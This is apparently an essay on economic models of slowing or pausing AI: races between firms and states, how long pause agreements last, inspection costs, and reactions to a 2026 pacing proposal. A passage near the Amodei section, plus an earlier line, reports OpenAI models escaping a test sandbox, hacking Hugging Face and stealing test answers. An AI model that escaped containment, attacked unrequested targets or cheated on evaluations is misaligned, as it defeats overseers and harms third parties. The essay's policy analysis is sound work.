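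Koh and Sanguanmoo define the best rule as the one with the best result in the worst case. The speed limit guarantees society at least as much as the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly with only its own information. The guarantee is therefore weak if the regulator is poorly informed. The theorem holds under any growth forecast, but the forecast still affects where the regulator should set the limit.

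The speed limit can allow time to make the technology safer, as well as to discover its dangers. In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology may become safe as researchers develop protections and governments pass laws, but this takes longer the more its use has already grown.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that governments should impose a limit today. They call the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave open how strict a limit should be and how anyone would enforce it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, finds the same gap in the political debate, where adjusting AI's speed has become popular but nobody has agreed on what it would mean in practice.

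### Danger in development, and rivals abroad

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI does damage only in the sectors that use it. It improves on a fixed schedule, and developing it is perfectly safe. A tax on hospitals or banks would have done nothing to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit could cover development, since their measure of scale can stand for either development or use, but they do not describe the particular dangers of a laboratory. (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) deals with development directly, in a model where safety research and AI progress compete for the same computing power.)

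This difference also changes how much output a delay loses. If a country limits the use of AI for a year, it loses one year of extra output while the technology keeps improving. Pausing development for a year makes every later level of the technology arrive a year late, which produces the lasting 21 percent loss under explosive growth. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that high growth can justify delay therefore supports limits on use, but does not by itself support a pause in development. In practice, limits on use can also slow development, because AI companies fund it partly with money from customers.

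The model also treats AI as one technology that either has a flaw or doesn't. Twenty years without a disaster would be good evidence that the system in use was safe, but weaker evidence about a new system with abilities the old one lacked. If each generation of AI brings new dangers, society has to keep learning, and its estimate of the chance of a flaw might never fall as smoothly as it does in the model.

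None of these models includes a rival country. As Gans points out, governments can learn from what happens elsewhere, so each may prefer to let another country experiment first. For civilian uses such as AI in schools, a hasty rival would help other countries, because it would take the risks and they would see the results. But if AI brings military power, a country that waits may fall behind. Adding that loss to the adoption rule would favour faster adoption, and explosive growth could make the loss very large.

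### The case against regulating early

*Radical Optionality* warns that governments that act too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while those that act too late may miss their chance. Opponents of early regulation stress the first danger, and they have some evidence that even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage innovation. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability law became possible.

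Such rules also cost more when they prevent more growth. Furman's *Regulating AI* cites estimates of AI's effect on annual productivity growth that range from 0.1 to 1 percentage point, so the cost of the same delay varies about tenfold even without explosive growth.

Acemoglu and Lensman answer that faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the future, which a short delay does not affect. In the two-period example, a sector that waits for a decade loses a third of AI's total benefit on the low-growth view, a quarter if output doubles each decade, and only 6 percent if output grows by 30 percent a year. But the example treats society as a single household that lives through both decades, so it leaves out the people who die during the delay, who are the basis of Bostrom's case for speed.

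The modellers address the worry about bad rules by proposing rules that change with the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes can fall as years pass without a disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, their speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Real regulators may be slower to change course, since agencies get used to their powers and established companies may like rules that keep out competitors. The argument for waiting before an irreversible step therefore applies to rules that are hard to repeal as well as to technologies that are hard to give up, and it favours limits that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

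## Models of when rival firms and states stop

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society can wait for evidence because no rival can overtake it while it waits. Companies and governments that build AI do have rivals, so each must guess what the others would do if it stopped. In formal models of such races, the size of the total gain often matters less than who gets it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early version, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.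 If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, each of $n$ teams chooses a safety level of

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or full safety if this exceeds 1. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, a disaster is 50 percent likely with two teams and 80 percent likely with five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether. If both teams' skills are public, however, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

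Success always has a value of 1 in this model, so a bigger prize matters only if it also changes the share of that value that the losers miss out on. The model has no option to stop, though teams can choose to be careful.

### When competing firms stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to stop improving their technology. Each firm improves at a steady speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. While either firm is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk at any moment depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

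Suppose a firm advances a little further while its rival stands still. Its profit rises permanently by some percentage, but it also risks losing all its future profit. Both the gain and the loss apply to the whole future, so the discount rate and the size of the profits cancel out. Advancing is worthwhile only while

$$\text{percentage gain from advancing alone} > \text{hazard rate}$$

If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither ever goes past the point where the two sides are equal.

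For example, suppose a firm's own advance raises its profit at a rate of 30 percent a year, and its rival's advance cuts that profit at a rate of 27 percent. The hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points a year. The firms race until the hazard rate reaches 30 percent, which takes 15 years and carries an 89 percent chance of disaster.

When both firms advance, most of each firm's gain comes at the other's expense, and profits grow by only 3 percent a year. If the firms decided jointly, they would stop after a year and a half, when the hazard rate reached 3 percent and the total risk was about 2 percent. At a discount rate of 4 percent, each firm's expected profits from the 15-year race are worth only 41 percent of what a joint decision would bring, and less than if neither firm had started.

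The proof that they stop by year 15 works backwards. If one firm has already stopped, the other also stops on reaching that point, because the gains from advancing alone no longer outweigh the risk. If both are still advancing, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Stopping therefore keeps a firm's current profits and ends the danger. Continuing could at best bring the gains from advancing alone, which are too small to justify the risk. The argument extends to any number of firms.

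It also explains why neither firm stops sooner. If one stopped after a year and a half, the other would still stand to gain 30 percent a year at a hazard rate of only 3 percent, so it would carry on alone to year 15. By then the firm that stopped would have lost 97 percent of its original profit and faced the same risk of disaster as if it had raced.

The table applies the same rule to other rates of gain and loss. The percentages in brackets are the total risk of disaster.

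| Gain from own advance | Loss from rival's advance | Gain when both advance | Competing firms stop after | A joint decision stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 15 years (89%) | 0 years (0%) |
| 30% | 27% | 3% | 15 years (89%) | 1.5 years (2%) |
| 6% | 3% | 3% | 3 years (9%) | 1.5 years (2%) |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 30 years (over 99%) | 15 years (89%) |

A race can therefore be long even when growth is low. Firms that could only take customers from each other would race for 15 years, even though they would gain nothing as a group. If the total gain were the same 3 percent but firms had much less to take from a rival, they would stop after three years. Explosive growth lengthens the race, but it also lengthens the race that firms would choose if they decided together.

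Even when the firms decide jointly, they count only their own lost profits, not the losses to the rest of society. Jones, by contrast, takes a year of life to be worth about six years of consumption. If the 3 percent were growth in everyone's consumption, his rule would require stopping the technology after three months, when the hazard rate reached 0.5 percent.

A larger market can even shorten a race. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms sell the same product and technical progress lowers their costs. Where demand is high, they already earn good margins, so cutting costs further raises profit by a smaller percentage and they stop earlier.

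These results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If it continues at the level they have reached, as state risk does, a firm compares its gain with

$$\frac{\text{yearly rise in the hazard rate}}{\text{discount rate} + \text{hazard rate}}$$

Suppose the discount rate is 4 percent and the hazard rate rises by 1 point a year. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, a firm should stop if its gain is below 20 percent a year. At a hazard rate of 10 percent, it should stop only if its gain is below 7 percent a year. Firms in a very dangerous world have less future profit to protect, so they take more risks. A warning that AI is already dangerous could therefore make firms less careful if they believe stopping would not make them safer.

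### Slow news and low trust

A firm may not notice at once that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps advancing, which takes profit from the firm that stopped and prolongs the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

An endless race requires very slow detection, though. Suppose the firms in the 30 and 27 percent example reach a stage where the hazard rate stays at 35 percent a year. With a discount rate of 4 percent, they can keep racing forever only if a firm takes more than about 27 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If detection is faster, both firms eventually stop. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they go somewhat past the point where they would have stopped if they could observe each other perfectly. The overshoot shrinks as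 detection gets faster.

Distrust does more damage, as Fudenberg and Koh show by supposing that each firm might be irrational and never stop. Their illustration assumes an extreme danger, a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year. If news takes two years on average to arrive, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. Below about 9 percent, every possible outcome is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17 percent, a firm becomes willing to stop first if it thinks the other is likely to hold out. At 50 percent, two rational firms have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever, but disaster still happens if either firm is irrational.

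More transparency can make it harder for rival firms to stop before it makes it easier. In one example, each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational. When news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both can stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. When news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof is safer, so both wait and neither stops. When it takes less than seven months, a firm can stop first because a rational rival will soon follow. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful, but in their model the harm comes from knowing how close the rival is.

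### Firms that race for a losing prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies can keep racing to build AGI even when achieving it has a negative expected value for the winner. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of companies, the expected value of winning becomes negative, but the companies still race.

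Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, why companies would race to build AGI despite the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose success is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth $-3$ to every company, and the winner causes one with a probability of 30 percent. The expected value of winning is then $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, while that of letting a rival win is $-0.9$. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each wants to be first.

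The same calculation shows how a growth forecast changes companies' incentives. If success is worth only 0.1, winning is worth $-0.83$ and losing is still worth $-0.9$, so a company would race as long as racing cost it less than the difference of 0.07. If success is worth 10, winning is worth 6.1 and the companies would not want to be stopped. Companies are therefore easier to persuade to accept rules when forecast growth is low, since rules that bound all of them would leave each better off. Bueno de Mesquita observes that a company may call for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

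Restricting resources such as computing power always delays AGI in this model, but it does not always make AGI safer. Extra resources make a catastrophe more likely when there are more companies than the critical number, but less likely when there are fewer, because each company can then do more safety work as well as move faster. The three economists therefore see merit in having fewer companies with more resources each. They also find that rivals slow down when a company can credibly commit to caution, and that a cautious public project can have the same effect. Having fewer companies would also give each of them more power, a drawback that this model of speed and safety leaves out.

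Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar result for states. Under great uncertainty, an investor with no rivals should usually wait before committing irreversibly, for much the same reason that Acemoglu and Lensman's society waits. Tan argues that a race removes this caution. Because the ruin would be shared, each state faces the same loss whether it races or waits, so only the advantage of going first affects its decision.

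Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing companies may also release AI too late, because each waits to learn from the others' experiments. They find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the companies' systems are similar. Gans thinks governments might also wait to learn from each other's experiments.

### When two states would both pause

States can also prefer a joint pause for purely selfish reasons. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out when this happens. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which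 would do harm of $C$ to each state.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when the technology is unpredictable. The parameter $\sigma$ measures this uncertainty. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, racing against an equally capable rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, it raises it only to 68 percent. Two equally capable states can both pause, with neither wanting to break ranks, when

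$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.3}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right) - 1$$

The table gives this threshold, along with the higher one at which a state would pause even while its rival raced.

| Winner's advantage $W$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Cost of catastrophe at which a joint pause is stable | Cost at which a state pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

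A smaller winner's advantage and moderate uncertainty both make a joint pause easier to sustain. Between the two thresholds, a race is also stable, so the states face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. If one state is ahead, a joint pause depends on the follower, which has more to gain from breaking it. With $W$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 0.1, a leader that would win 73 percent of the time accepts a joint pause once the cost reaches 0.4, but the follower accepts one only once it reaches 2.8. A leader that is far enough ahead may even pause alone while the follower races to overtake it.

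The growth forecast affects both $C$ and $W$. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, so if explosive growth makes victory ten times as valuable, $C$ falls from 5 to 0.5. With $W$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 0.1, a joint pause is no longer stable. It becomes stable again if the loser gets at least 42 percent of the winner's benefit, for example by copying the technology or buying its products.

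The pause in this model is closer to what writers on this subject usually call pacing. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. This makes pausing look better than it would if it only delayed the danger. The thresholds also depend on the 15 percent risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If that risk is 5 percent, the threshold of 1.6 rises to 2.9.

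Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, the creation of safety institutes, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and polls are weak evidence of how a government would weigh the loss of a military advantage.

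### How long an agreement can last

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model stop for good, but a government could agree to pause and secretly start again. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long an agreement could last despite the temptation to cheat. He takes several of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause together from 2035 to 2040.

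The follower in Gan's example is six months behind the leader while both race. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and less is left to learn as the gap closes. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its apparent lead.

Now suppose both countries pause and honour the agreement. The gap between their models stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. If the follower broke the agreement at the start, it would take 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a secret programme and respond.

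Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country gains from it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught, $q$, satisfies

$$3.2\,(1-q) + 1\,q \le 2.5$$

which requires $q$ to be at least 32 percent. As the time to catch up gets shorter, inspectors must work harder to have the same chance of finding the programme. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In the main example, the cost reaches that limit when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

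| Case | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

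A follower that does all its own research at the leader's scale would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement is hardest to keep between countries with similar computing power. This seems to conflict with Roussel and colleagues' formulas, in which a joint pause is easiest between equals because a weaker follower has more to gain from racing. Gan also accounts for the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance, which is longer for a country that is well ahead.

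The catch-up time shortens because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the supply of chips would keep that time at 12 months. Gan does not model such a freeze, or the possibility that companies would buy fewer chips during a pause. Either could make the agreement last longer.

### Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and the value of control

Gan's main example assumes a takeoff of 18 months at full speed, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When he doubles the takeoff to 36 months, the follower's catch-up time after two years of compliance rises only from 5.7 to 5.8 months, and the agreement lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could therefore still agree on how long a pause would hold.

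They would disagree more about what the pause achieves. A two-year joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent with an 18-month takeoff, and from 87 to 26 percent with a 36-month takeoff. These figures are based on an assumed 75 percent risk for a single country developing at full speed, which Gan treats as the top of a range, and on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower also completes its takeoff, the risk with a two-year pause in the 18-month case is 79 percent.

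A growth forecast matters more through its effect on how much countries value control of the most advanced AI. Gan sets this value at 4, compared with 1 for everything else a country would lose in a catastrophe. He chose both numbers without evidence. If control is worth 8, his formulas give an agreement that lasts only until about month 11. If both values double, it lasts until about month 19, almost the same as with his original numbers. If control is worth only 2, a country gains no more by cheating than by complying, so the agreement needs no inspections to deter cheating. Explosive growth therefore shortens an agreement mainly if the benefits go to whoever controls the AI.

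Greater danger makes an agreement more valuable but the threat to restart less believable. If a race is 80 percent likely to end in catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race, and the follower knows this. In Gan's calculation, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Both countries would then keep the agreement from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the assumed full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost at once. The main example avoids this problem because its payoffs assume a 40 percent risk for a race.

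Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a serious loss. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. Cheating would be as tempting as he supposes only if a brief lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a military attack. If it is less useful than that, the agreement could last longer.

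### What inspectors would have to check

Verification has to do more than reveal cheating. A US assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and from having time to respond. In the AI Futures Project's plan, each country would declare its computing power, and its research would be open to the other side. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters of computers.

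A cheater may need quite little computing power. In Gan's main example, the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, so its own research is equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power could do. A secret programme on that scale would be much harder to spot than the enormous data centres that Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to find. Inspectors would need a nearly complete count of chips, and both countries would need to protect their existing research so that a cheater could not build on it.

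Deterrence also provides only limited security. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require inspections costing about 5.2 on Gan's scale, more than three times what either country would pay. A government that distrusted its rival's judgement, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, might insist on this higher standard and refuse to sign.

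Gan's figures for the cost of inspections include only the resources that inspectors use, not the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect inspections to expose. Doubling that cost is enough to rule out his agreement from the start, so even a moderate fear of spying could prevent it. False alarms would make an agreement harder still, since a country that restarted by mistake would set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Repeated renewals might help, because a country that expects many years of cooperation has more to lose by cheating.

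### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Two international initiatives from November 2026 would supply some of the information an agreement needs, but neither provides for a pause. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. President Macron, who hosted the meeting, also gave priority to sharing alerts about serious incidents and making developers take responsibility for their models.

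France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed Macron's Paris Call, along with ten companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

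Shared tests can show how dangerous a model is only once a developer submits it, so they cannot find a model that a government is training in secret. Without a limit, inspectors also have no violation to report. The declaration leaves out the United States and China, the two parties to the agreement that Gan studies. The declaration could still help the companies that signed. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a believable promise of caution by one company slows the others, and outside testing is a way to make such a promise believable.

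The UN proposal is broader but less advanced. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to the Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

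So far this is a request that does not oblige any country to admit inspectors or stop training a model. Its most useful part for a future pause is the work on common verification methods, because countries could develop these before agreeing on any limit. If such methods halved the cost of inspections, the agreement in Gan's main example would last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9.

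## Amodei's 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and its reception

The Paris Call and the UN proposal would help governments judge how dangerous AI models are, but neither would slow the models' improvement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their most capable models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under his proposal, companies would keep training new models rather than pause, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it.

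More than 1,200 AI company employees had already published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the ability to slow down later with a third party's support. The think tank IFP, which puts the number of signers at over 1,300, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

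### What Amodei expects and what changed his mind

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. "Greatly" could mean growth of 6 percent a year or 30, but it rules out Acemoglu's forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it.

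Hopes for AI in medicine make a slowdown harder to defend. By Bostrom's reasoning, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Someone who expects little from AI in medicine can accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

In an earlier essay, Amodei had called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI because its economic and military value was too great for anyone to persuade them to stop. Two developments in 2026 convinced him that companies should slow down anyway.

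One of Amodei's concerns is the speed of AI research. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He fears this feedback loop could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Like Aschenbrenner's prediction of automated research, this concern doesn't depend on a GDP forecast.

The other was OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. According to Nolan, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, and stole the answers to the test they were taking. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He fears an internet takeover, which he thinks could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If Acemoglu's forecast is right, one such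 attack could destroy as much value as AI adds to US output in a year or more.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their safety was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do behave in these ways, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

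### The three steps and the forecasts behind them

Amodei's first step is for each leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. The case for this step doesn't depend on an economic forecast, because a team of evaluators costs very little compared with an AI company's other spending, whether growth is low or explosive.

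In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. The output lost would depend on the growth forecast. Working at half speed for two years would delay every later model by one year. That delay would cost the United States about $220 billion over a decade under Acemoglu's forecast, or 21 percent of output with 30 percent growth. A two-year delay would raise the losses to about $420 billion and 38 percent.

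The benefit of the second step depends on how fast AI research is moving. If models were improving slowly, safety research could keep up without a slowdown. The case for the step is therefore strongest if research moves quickly while the wider economy grows slowly, because a slowdown would then prevent a lot of danger and sacrifice little output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to change slowly but doubt that models will escape control. Amodei expects both fast research and fast growth, so he has to show that the extra safety is worth a large loss of output.

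The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and verifiable. It relies on a forecast of how much a country could gain by cheating. The models of rival states suggest that explosive growth makes an agreement harder to keep if most of the benefit goes to the winner.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into five principles for US legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced models more generally. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a step similar to those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states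 must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely.

### China and the value of a lead

Amodei's plan would slow American companies while holding Chinese ones back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) adds that he wants action against distillation by Chinese companies. Amodei told CBS News that his toughest dilemma was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

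A higher growth forecast strengthens the economic case for this policy's chip controls but makes its agreement with China harder to reach. On the low-growth view, a lead of a year or two adds almost nothing to output, so the controls need a military justification. Explosive growth would make a lead worth much more, but it would also give China a stronger reason to reject an agreement that keeps it behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get China to agree to a mutual deal.

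Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges the military justification. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, there would be little reason to assume the United States still controlled it.

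Chinese reactions were hostile. Beijing described the plan as a Cold War script, and the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and vicious competition. The commentators Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, thought American companies wanted to slow down because their lead was shrinking. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, since each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

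Their economic premise is that the most advanced models give their owners a fairly small and temporary advantage. Qi supports it with Stanford's estimate that the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent. But a small gap also gives Amodei more reason to worry. If Chinese companies are that close, a slowdown by the United States alone could soon put them ahead, and their models could soon be as dangerous as the American ones.

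Avi Parrack of Forethought argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States can slow frontier AI development because its important advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not being a few months ahead in research. More computing power allows more automated researchers and more experiments, so the United States could speed up again later. It could also run more AI workers in its economy and, if needed, its military.

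The size of that advantage depends on how well computing power converts into research. If research speed doubles whenever computing power quadruples, nine times as much computing power makes research three times as fast. American companies could then cut their speed by two thirds and still match Chinese companies working without outside help. But a follower also learns from the leader's models, so the United States could probably slow down by less than that. Parrack also considers two possibilities that would weaken his argument: China could pool its computing power, or export controls could fail. The advantage in AI workers matters most if growth is explosive. On the low-growth view, having nine times as many AI workers would add little to output, though falling behind would also do little harm.

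### The response in Washington

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he said whoever wins with AI wins. This assumes that most of the gains from AI will go to one country, as Aschenbrenner's case for racing does.

US House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument on national security grounds. He said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, and that companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had urged Congress to resist an emergency moratorium (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026).

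Johnson rejected something Amodei had not proposed, since pacing lets progress continue. His two claims are also hard to reconcile, because if a slowdown would hand China the advantage, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Johnson opposed an international agency to regulate AI, but he expected Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to discuss AI and make commitments to each other. According to Qi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a position between Amodei's and Johnson's, saying that AI companies should answer for what they create but that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

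David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objected mainly to what the companies wanted from the government. Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that rival companies could discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down, but to stop asking for permission to "form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said fears about AI were becoming a panic.

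Sacks assumes that companies already bear enough of the losses from unsafe AI to be careful. Liability gives them a reason to avoid ordinary harm, and the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability also doesn't stop a careful company from losing customers to a reckless one before an accident happens.

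Sacks considers the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with Bloomberg. This view creates a further difficulty because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals can race for years even when both would gain by stopping early together, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on when to stop. Sacks was more open to transparency rules and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

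### Commercial motives

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

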